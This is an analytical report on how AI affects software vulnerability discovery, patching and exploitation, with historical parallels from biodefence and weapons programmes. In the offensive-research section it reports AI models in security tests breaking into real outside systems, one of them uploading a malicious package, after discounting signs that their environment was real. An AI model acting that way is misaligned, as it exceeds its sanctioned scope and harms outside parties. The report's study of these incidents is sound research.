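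A patch also protects nobody until users install it. According to Tenable (2026), Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median organisation took 43 days to patch, up from 32, and that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. AI probably didn't cause the slowdown, because Tenable summarised the study before most of this year's surge in discoveries. But these organisations now have far more patches to install because of AI.

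In the simple model of software flaws based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, better discovery eventually favours defenders only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. Open-source projects are well below that threshold. Large companies may have passed it, but few publish enough information to tell.

### Did attackers need AI?

Attackers have used AI, but it matters whether the technology made an attack possible or only made it cheaper. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case, a 2025 campaign in which a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. However, the group relied mainly on hacking tools that anyone can obtain, and some of the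 passwords Claude reported finding didn't work. A government could have staffed the same campaign with people, but AI probably let the group reach more targets with fewer of them.

Attacks on newly published flaws are harder to classify. Models can now do much of the work of turning a patch or public notice into an exploit. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records system, on 8 November and set up vulnerable copies as decoys. The first attacks arrived the next day, and there were 1,053 by 27 November. In under four minutes, one intruder stole a database password and planted a test file to confirm they could run their own code.

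Baines says the attackers had purpose-built tools, possibly written by AI. But the flaws were of familiar kinds, and long before language models existed, skilled people could exploit flaws like these within a day. The case is good evidence that defenders have very little time after publication, but it does little to show that AI is the reason.

A rise in published exploit code is also weak evidence of new skill. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for all of 2025. Fake AI-written exploits have become common for widely publicised flaws, and the most common reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no exploit code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) nevertheless concludes that AI is measurably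 changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

The evidence that AI has lowered attackers' costs is so far much better than the evidence that it has given them new abilities. This could change quickly, and investigators might not notice at first. A company that runs its own model can search its logs for misuse, as Anthropic did, but nobody can do this for a model that attackers have downloaded.

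### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing was mainly meant to give defenders time before attackers had a similar model, and they got a little under five months. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared its ability to build complete exploits to that of Mythos Preview. In one set of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 produced 50 exploits and Mythos Preview 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. The first one that anyone could download appeared less than three months later.

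Government testers had already seen the gap between open-weight and closed models narrow. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Similarly, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched a closed model that was four months older.

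Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Low prices help criminals, but they also help defenders who can't afford the leading models.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Targeted training, and not just general improvement, therefore contributed to a skill that is now available to everyone. Like its American rivals, Z.ai also published the model's scores on hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench, whose development Anthropic had supported. This doesn't show that concern about risk caused the training, since Z.ai may simply have wanted a model that could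 compete with American ones.

By 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco takes this point from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The model had been available for little more than a month, and investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used. The lack of known attacks is therefore some evidence against an immediate disaster, but little evidence about the longer term.

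### When an attack helps defence

An attack on a signature scheme called HAWK shows how offensive research can help defenders. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. If a key had 128 bits of strength, this would reduce the attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

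The discovery came before anyone relied on HAWK, so there was nothing to patch and nothing for criminals to attack. If HAWK had already protected banks and software updates, people would have had to rush to replace it, which could have taken years. Developers can get the same benefit by using AI to search new code for flaws before they release it, as some Glasswing partners now do. For software already in use, the benefit depends on how quickly people can repair it.

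Some offensive tests have also harmed outsiders without making any model more skilled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI's test models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Meta and Google confirmed intrusions of their own. Better isolation would prevent most of these incidents without reducing testing.

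### Deciding who counts as a defender

Developers have tried to keep their strongest hacking models away from attackers by checking who wants to use them. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in February, people and companies verify their identity to get fuller help with security work. Daybreak has two levels. Blue covers common defensive tasks with OpenAI's ordinary models, and Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive work. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some safeguards for security professionals. In October the company merged it with Glasswing into a single three-tier scheme (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

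Anthropic restricts tasks as well as people. Opus 5 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that customers receive. A company normally has the source code of its own products, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The rule is a sensible rough filter, but it doesn't protect open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It also hinders a hospital that wants to check equipment whose supplier keeps the source code secret.

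Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 much more briefly, giving selected security partners access two weeks before everyone else. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the lasting registration schemes of OpenAI and Anthropic. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so even a project that began work on the first day would have had little time to spare.

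Attackers can also steal access. VulnCheck watched intruders break into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and collect passwords and keys, probably including some for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. A stolen account from an approved organisation would be especially valuable. Schemes that limit access to approved organisations therefore make the skill harder to obtain, but are unlikely to stop a determined group.

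### Must defenders keep pace?

Both companies justify these programmes by arguing that attackers will soon have powerful models whatever responsible developers do. OpenAI calls the time before then a "defender's window". GLM-5.3 arrived even earlier than Anthropic had suggested, which supports the premise. But the argument supports giving defenders access to existing models more clearly than it supports building stronger ones, because open-weight models follow the leading closed models by a few months, and each advance in the closed models may help open-weight models reach the next level sooner.

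The think tank IAPS doubts that defenders can keep pace with attackers. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers. For instance, a hospital has to test a patch before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, while a criminal can try an unreliable exploit on a thousand targets and lose little when most attempts fail. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans, and more into securing their own systems and those of businesses.

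Garrity thinks the companies have exaggerated the danger. He believes AI has had a real but modest effect on exploitation, and that wider access is more likely to help defenders than attackers. His figures for the first half of the year support him, but they end before GLM-5.3 appeared. His employer also has an interest in the debate, because it sells help with deciding which flaws to patch first.

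These critics disagree about access, but most of the evidence suggests that more help would do the most good in repairing flaws. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also puts maintainers under more pressure by cutting the time they normally get before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. The company explains that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw no longer stays secret for three months. This is consistent with its ledger, where about 1,670 findings were marked as duplicates in November, up from two in September, though some may duplicate Anthropic's own reports. When attackers can find the same flaws, a long delay mainly protects the attackers. But if maintainers can't repair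 a flaw within 30 days, Anthropic's own notice could lead attackers to it.

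## Statistical studies of security tools and published vulnerabilities

Security researchers were arguing about when to publish software flaws long before AI found thousands of them. Supporters of full disclosure (telling everyone at once) say it warns users and pushes vendors to write a patch. Opponents say it shows attackers how to exploit the flaw while users are still exposed. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have tested both claims using records of real attacks.

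### Attacks before and after publication

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, or decoy computers. Nearly all traffic reaching a honeypot is suspect because it has no legitimate users. They picked 328 known flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. To estimate the effect of publication, they compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret.

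By this method, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Both figures seem to result from a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation counts this as a rise. Correcting the sign reduces the effect of publication to about 0.25 attacks a day and almost eliminates the benefit of patching.

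Arora and colleagues placed more trust in a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time. In that regression, publication was associated with about 0.11 extra attacks a day, and the release of a patch with a further 0.17. A patch can attract attacks because it shows where the flaw was. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch appeared at the same time, and 40 days after when there was none. However, the honeypots ran for only about 58 days in total, so they could easily have missed earlier attacks.

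The study's main weakness is its small sample of attacked flaws, only 44 out of 328. Honeypots also mostly record indiscriminate attacks, because an attacker targeting a particular company has no reason to attack a decoy. The results are reasonable evidence that attackers learn from patches, but a poor measure of how much they learn.

According to *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, disclosing a flaw also makes the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Counting only the extra attacks therefore leaves out a benefit of disclosure, because the flaw might otherwise have stayed unpatched for longer.

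### Telling the vendor first

Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008) later analysed a much larger dataset in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, with 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007. The alerts came from intrusion detection systems at clients of the security company SecureWorks. These systems compare network traffic with the "signatures" of known attacks. The researchers compared flaws that finders had sold to two private programmes, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, with flaws disclosed in other ways. The programmes pass on the details privately so that vendors can prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public.

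Attackers eventually exploited flaws from both groups at similar rates, but they appeared to take longer to exploit those sold privately. At any given moment in the first month, the risk of a first attack on a privately sold flaw was about 45% of the risk for other flaws. In the first week, it was about 27%. Both results are fairly weak because they are significant only at the 10% level and attackers exploited only 39 flaws within a week. There is stronger evidence that private sale was associated with fewer alerts, by about 28% per flaw.

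The journal version, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012), reports that private sale also reduced the overall risk of exploitation, a result absent from the earlier version. The main weakness of both versions is that the programmes did not buy flaws at random. For instance, they bought relatively few of the flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, and few of those caused by careless handling of input. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for everything that makes a flaw attractive.

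The risk of exploitation in the first week was more than five times as high for flaws that had a detection signature when they became public as for those that did not. Ransbotham and colleagues suggested that attackers study signatures to learn how a flaw works, which would mean that defensive work helps attackers. But an intrusion detection system cannot recognise an attack until it has a signature for it, so early attacks on the other flaws may simply have gone unrecorded.

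Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure with limited disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor or security companies first. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks and spread them to more targets, but the total number of attacks stayed about the same. An earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found that full disclosure spread attacks slightly more widely and slightly reduced their total number.

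In a summary for LSE's business blog, the two researchers wrote that the alerts came from 960 firms and that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They took this as a sign that defenders had responded faster, and warned against concluding that limited disclosure is better. The attacks might also have ended sooner because attackers moved on to newer flaws. As in the earlier work, the people who found each flaw chose how to disclose it, so the two groups of flaws may have differed from the start.

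These results fit the definition of acceleration well, because publication changed the timing of attacks much more clearly than their number. Earlier attacks do more damage if users have not yet patched their software, and less if defenders also respond sooner. Alerts record attempted attacks rather than losses, so they cannot show which effect was larger.

### Does published attack code cause attacks?

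A working exploit helps attackers more than a description of the flaw does. The best-known figures on its effect come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free service that estimates how likely attackers are to use each published flaw. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, built from 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Security companies recorded attacks on 921 of them (3.7%) within a year of publication.

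The exploitation rate was 16.5% among flaws with code in Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, and 37.1% among flaws with "weaponised" code, meaning code built into a ready-made attack tool such as Metasploit. Flaws without code in the archive had a rate of about 2.4%, but there were so many of them that they made up roughly 60% of all exploited flaws. Attackers therefore often exploited flaws without using code from the archive, although they may have found code elsewhere.

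Jacobs and colleagues then controlled for the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of web pages discussing it. Their model adds up points for each feature to get a total L, and the probability of exploitation is 1/(1 + exp(−L)). Public code adds 1.50 points and weaponised code another 2.00, which multiply the odds by about 4.5 and 7.4. The effect on the probability depends on the flaw's total before these points are added. The table applies the formula to a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely and is discussed on three web pages.

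| Vendor | No public code | Public code | Public and weaponised code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% | 88% |
| A vendor without its own term in the model | 2% | 8% | 38% |

The difference between 18% and 49% for the Microsoft flaw can't be read as the effect of publishing code, because researchers tend to write code for flaws that attackers would want anyway. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found that public code is most common for types of flaw that are easy to exploit and have a high impact. The EPSS model includes some of these features, but not how many valuable targets run the software or how reliably an exploit works.

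The attack may also come before the published exploit code. A researcher who hears that criminals are using a flaw has a good reason to reproduce it, and the EPSS model records only whether code exists, not when it appeared. Careless record-keeping can make this problem worse. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a database that had stored every Exploit-DB entry as an observed attack. Correcting this error cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

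Public exploit code also makes attacks easier to detect, because defenders use it to write detection rules. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 45 flaws and found that for 33 of them, Python exploit code was public a median of 22 days before the first published rule. If attacks on flaws with public code are more likely to be detected, the EPSS figures exaggerate how much more often those flaws are attacked.

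Allodi and Massacci found a weaker link, concluding that an entry in Exploit-DB is not a good indicator of real attacks (summarised in *Expected Exploitability*, 2021). *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the third version of EPSS is 82% better than earlier ones at picking out exploited flaws. Better forecasts do not solve the problem of selection, however. Defenders can use public code as a warning sign whether or not it causes attacks, but anyone deciding whether to publish code needs to know whether it does. A fairer test would follow attacks on the same flaw before and after its code appeared, and compare them with attacks on similar flaws whose code came out later.

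### Tools built for testers

Companies hire testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Attackers now routinely use three of the testers' best-known tools as well. Metasploit, which the security researcher HD Moore released in 2003, is a free collection of exploits in a common format, so users can launch an exploit without writing it. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network and is sending commands to captured machines. Mimikatz extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers.

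Mimikatz illustrates both sides of the argument. Its author, the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, had warned Microsoft that Windows kept passwords in a recoverable form, and released the tool in 2011 after the company played down the problem. Microsoft later changed Windows so that it no longer kept these passwords by default, but by then criminals and state groups had adopted the tool. NotPetya, destructive software that Western governments attributed to the Russian military, used a version of it in 2017 to spread through company networks.

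Counts of attackers' servers suggest that malicious use of security tools is common. The security company Recorded Future tracked more than 10,000 servers that controlled malicious software in 2020, and about a quarter ran Cobalt Strike or Metasploit. Another company, Proofpoint, reported that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose 161% between 2019 and 2020. The true share could be lower, because some of the servers may have belonged to legitimate testers and both companies are better at spotting well-known tools than custom ones.

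Paul Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, made the most systematic attempt to connect public tools with attackers. In 2020 he collected 129 openly available offensive tools and searched malicious software and published investigations for signs of their code. He found the tools in use throughout the criminal world and among state-backed groups, so even attackers who could afford their own programmers saved work by using them. But attackers made little use of public tools for stealing saved passwords, perhaps because underground sellers already offered good ones, and they tended to avoid tools that took expertise to operate.

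Litvak's map shows that attackers use public tools, but it doesn't show what they would have done without them. A state group could probably have written a replacement for Mimikatz, while a less skilled criminal might have had to buy one or give up. The tools therefore seem more likely to have made attacks easier than to have created new abilities, at least for the strongest groups. The same is true of most documented attacks with AI so far.

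Efforts to stop criminals using Cobalt Strike offer some evidence about the effects of restricting access to a security tool. Its owner, Fortra, sells it only to customers it has checked, but criminals had long used stolen and altered copies. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and an association of health organisations obtained a US court order to disrupt servers that used these copies. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation, supported by Europol, that reported 690 internet addresses to service providers. By the end of the week, 593 were offline. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

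That is a large fall for a tool that criminals had already copied, but attacks may have fallen by less because some groups had switched to alternatives such as Sliver, a free tool that also began as a product for testers. The operation depended on finding servers that communicate over the internet, so the method would work better for commercial AI models than for downloaded ones.

### Automated testing as a public service

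OSS-Fuzz has a much better record for defenders. Google started it in 2016, two years after a flaw called Heartbleed exposed passwords and other secrets on a large share of the world's websites. The service uses fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Google runs these tests continuously and free of charge for important open-source projects. According to Google, by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects.

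Attackers can use fuzzing too, and the main programs for it are free. But several features of OSS-Fuzz favour defenders. It reports each flaw privately to the maintainers, who normally have 90 days before the details become public. It also tests new code soon after programmers write it, so maintainers can often fix a mistake before it reaches users. And it gives volunteers computing power they could not afford, whereas a determined attacker could pay for it anyway. Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues studied 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs in 2021 and found that the service often detected bugs quickly and that developers often fixed them quickly.

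These totals do not measure prevented attacks. Many of the bugs would have been useless to an attacker, and nobody knows how many of the others an attacker would have found. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* discusses an argument that attackers benefit when software has many flaws that are each unlikely to be found. Rescorla saw little sign that searching for flaws made software much better and concluded that the harms of disclosure outweighed its benefits.

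OSS-Fuzz partly addresses this by catching new flaws before they accumulate. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* also reaches a more hopeful conclusion by simulating the market for unknown flaws. It suggests that paying for better discovery tools reduces attackers' supply of flaws more efficiently than paying more for each flaw. HackerOne runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, so it had no obvious reason to prefer this result, but the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

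Xiaomi also used the service's archive to train AI models, which the service's founders could hardly have planned for. A programme can therefore help defenders for years and later contribute to a dual-use skill, even if its own tests never directly helped attackers.

### Which advantages survive faster attackers?

Publishing security tools and vulnerabilities helped defenders most when a fix was ready before attackers learned of the flaw. Testing before release gives defenders this advantage in full, and AI does not weaken it. Defenders also keep the advantage when the vendor can update the software itself, as with a website or a browser that installs patches automatically.

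It is weaker where users have to install patches. In the honeypot study, the first attack took 16 days even when a patch had shown attackers where to look. Attackers now sometimes need only a day, far less than most organisations take to patch. In open-source projects, attackers can also see a repair as soon as a maintainer adds it to the public code. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with patches on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. For 97.1% of them, the repair was public before the flaw was announced, by a median of 18 days. Language models can cheaply read every change to thousands of projects, which few attackers once had the patience to do. Maintainers could respond by publishing the repair, the warning and the new version together.

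Pressure on vendors may also achieve less than it used to, because many open-source volunteers now have more reports than they can handle. Disclosure speeds up patching when a vendor has the staff but lacks the motivation. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure helped attackers most when many flaws were appearing at once, possibly because security staff were overloaded. If that still holds, this year is a bad time to publish details without a patch, because the number of flaws is at a record high.

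Early evidence shows less harm than this reasoning suggests. Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, with no detectable rise in the number exploited. However, attackers didn't have the model for most of that time.

Attackers' lack of skill has also protected defenders. Litvak found that attackers neglected public tools that were hard to use, and suggested that researchers make their tools more complicated. An AI model that can read unfamiliar code, adapt it and explain each step would remove much of that protection, including against tools that have been public for years.

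## Historical cases: biodefence, virus research and missile defence

Records of cyberattacks show how people use existing tools, but reveal much less about why a group or government decides to acquire a weapon. Documents and interviews from older weapons programmes sometimes explain those decisions. Critics of several programmes have also argued that work on a threat helped to create it.

### Drawing an enemy's attention

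In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, Zawahiri and Atif started a weapons programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

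*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses the term "attention hazard" for cases in which drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk, even though the idea is already public. Someone who wants to cause harm must search for a good method among countless options. If a country's experts talk mainly about defending against viruses, they suggest to an enemy that viruses are more promising than, say, explosives. The hint is most useful when the experts have correctly identified the country's greatest weaknesses. Trying to hide an idea can also backfire, because an enemy who notices a clumsy attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom still thought that investigating risks tends to reduce them overall, though he presented this more as a hope than a finding.

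Al-Zawahiri's message is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, since he was writing privately and had no obvious reason to invent the story. He may have been thinking of a television appearance in November 1997, when William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. But George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Al-Qaeda's committee for weapons of mass destruction also dated from the early 1990s. The public warnings may therefore have revived or redirected an existing interest.

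The programme achieved very little. Its first scientist, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, travelled to Europe to look for a dangerous strain of anthrax and a vaccine, obtained neither, and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree and had to leave his laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion began. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first thought, but there is no sign that it produced a usable weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment but also failed with anthrax, partly because it had only a harmless strain used in vaccines.

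One memorandum cannot show how often warnings have this effect. After 2001, officials and journalists worried just as publicly about "dirty bombs", which would scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but no terrorist group is known to have set one off. Warnings that nobody took up are easy to overlook, because historians have little reason to write about them.

An attention hazard does most harm when attackers have overlooked a method that they could easily adopt. Criminals already know about hacking, so a new exploit benchmark is unlikely to give them the idea. It might help them choose a model, though, and they would only have to download it, whereas a biological attack takes a microbiologist and a laboratory. Warnings about AI and biology are more likely to give someone a new idea, but most of the obstacles that stopped Rauf would remain.

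### Deceiving the Soviet Union

American intelligence once deliberately tried to steer an enemy's attention. In C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), the journalist David Wise describes Operation Shocker, in which an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, pretended to spy for the Soviet Union for 21 years. From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the US Army developed nerve agents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let him hand over real secrets so that the Soviets would trust him, then approved a deception about GJ, a nerve agent that was deadly but too unstable to store in a weapon. According to Wise's sources, the aim was to make Soviet chemists waste time and money trying to copy it.

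Wise's book *Cassidy's Run* (2000) raises the possibility that the plan backfired and spurred the Soviet Union to create a more powerful nerve agent. A Soviet chemist had revealed one, Novichok, which he described as ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal. The evidence for a connection is circumstantial, and the Pentagon refused to release its files to Wise. Kirkus Reviews thought he had worked hard to make the story more spectacular than it was. Soviet chemists had other reasons to look for new agents. A senior Soviet general later said his country could not accept American superiority in chemical weapons and had matched every American method of delivering them. The real secrets Cassidy passed on may have added as much to that pressure as the false ones did.

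A separate deception about biological weapons may have mattered more. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. As Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the FBI and the army then used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was continuing in secret. Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000) identifies the agent as Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of the year. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme and continued it in breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

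The order of events fits the claim that the deception encouraged the expansion. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, found some support for this claim. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they concluded that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. Soviet documents that researchers obtained in 2006 do not mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is only weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

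Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives more weight to people inside the Soviet system. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw that Soviet biology was falling behind and looked for a way to fund it. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's leaders would not pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing biological weapons programme and had to answer colleagues who considered it useless. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings about a continuing American programme, though the KGB had reasons to claim one existed whatever its agents reported.

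The deception probably helped Ovchinnikov argue his case, but the expansion is unlikely to have depended on it. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, when no other country had such a programme. The evidence that Soviet scientists learned from American publications is firmer. Leitenberg reports that the Pentagon carelessly published technical details of its biological munitions in 1962 and 1972, and that Soviet designers apparently copied them.

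Neither deception was safety work, so the episode is only indirect evidence about the effects of prioritising a risk. But it shows how someone who wants to build a capability can use a rival's rumoured progress to get funding. An AI researcher or company could make the same argument today, and few politicians could check it.

### Biodefence and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, the government had been spending $414 million a year on civilian biodefence before the attacks, and it requested about $7.6 billion for 2005. By June 2004, more than 300 facilities and 11,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous microbes and toxins. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader,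 wanted a research effort larger than the Manhattan Project, according to a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Leitenberg believed officials had grossly exaggerated the threat of catastrophic bioterrorism and were making the problem worse.

Within weeks of the attacks, press reports collected by the National Security Archive suggested that the powder closely resembled what the American weapons programme had once made. The FBI eventually concluded that the letters had come from Bruce Ivins, a biodefence scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in his care, and investigators found no good explanation for his late nights in the laboratory. They suggested that he had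 wanted to save a struggling vaccine programme by creating alarm about anthrax.

In 2011, a US National Academies panel reviewing the science in the investigation judged it less conclusive than the FBI had claimed. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, and the panel thought science alone could not establish their source. The panel did not examine the rest of the FBI's case or decide whether Ivins was guilty.

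If the FBI was right, a defence programme supplied the material, the skill and perhaps the motive for the worst biological attack in modern American history. The rapid growth in biodefence came after the attack, so it cannot have caused it. The earlier programme was much smaller, and the army would probably have wanted one anyway to protect soldiers against Soviet anthrax. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that many people thought the letters confirmed catastrophic scenarios. But an attack by an expert from a military laboratory would be poor evidence of what a terrorist group could do.

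Jonathan Tucker already suspected an insider when he wrote his article in 2004, before the FBI had identified Ivins. He thought that dangerous material was more likely to leak through trusted staff than through a break-in, and the new money was bringing in many more staff. If each authorised person has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing the material in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% with 1,100 people and about 10% with 11,000.

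Tucker mainly criticised "science-based threat assessment", in which government laboratories make and study possible weapons to design defences against them. He argued that terrorists lacked the abilities it assumed they had, and that scientists were bad at guessing what an enemy would invent. He also feared that foreign governments might treat the work as preparation for an attack and start their own programmes. He took this idea, a biological version of the security dilemma, from Koblentz's *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003).

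A secret American project had already shown how hard it is to separate biodefence from weapons development. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that a CIA contractor had rebuilt and tested a Soviet-designed biological bomblet. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows countries to keep microbes for protective purposes, but critics argued that its ban on munitions has no such exception and that the project therefore broke it. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* concludes that threat assessment makes attacks more likely by weakening international norms against deliberately causing disease.

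Officials replied that they had to study new threats early because vaccines and drugs take so long to develop. Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran a threat-analysis office in the Department of Homeland Security, said his staff would not make microbes more dangerous just to see what would happen, but might study such a change if they had validated information indicating that somebody else had already made it. This reasonably answers the charge that the government was inventing threats, but foreign governments still had no way to check it.

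American biodefence spending has also had useful results. It helped pay for the development of the main vaccine that doctors used against mpox in 2022. DARPA began funding Moderna's work on mRNA in 2013, seven years before the company produced a COVID-19 vaccine. Tucker himself had recommended investing in fast, general ways of making treatments, because other countries could not mistake them for weapons. There is no public evidence that any government started a weapons programme in response to American threat assessment, although governments hide such programmes well.

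AI companies that give vetted defenders their strongest models face the same problem with insiders. But these companies can record every request to a model that runs on their own computers, whereas a scientist can carry microbes out of a laboratory in a vial.

### Making a virus in order to study it

H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a substitute for people. The US National Institutes of Health funded both teams. Research on the threat clearly produced it in this case, because the scientists set out to make a virus that could spread between mammals.

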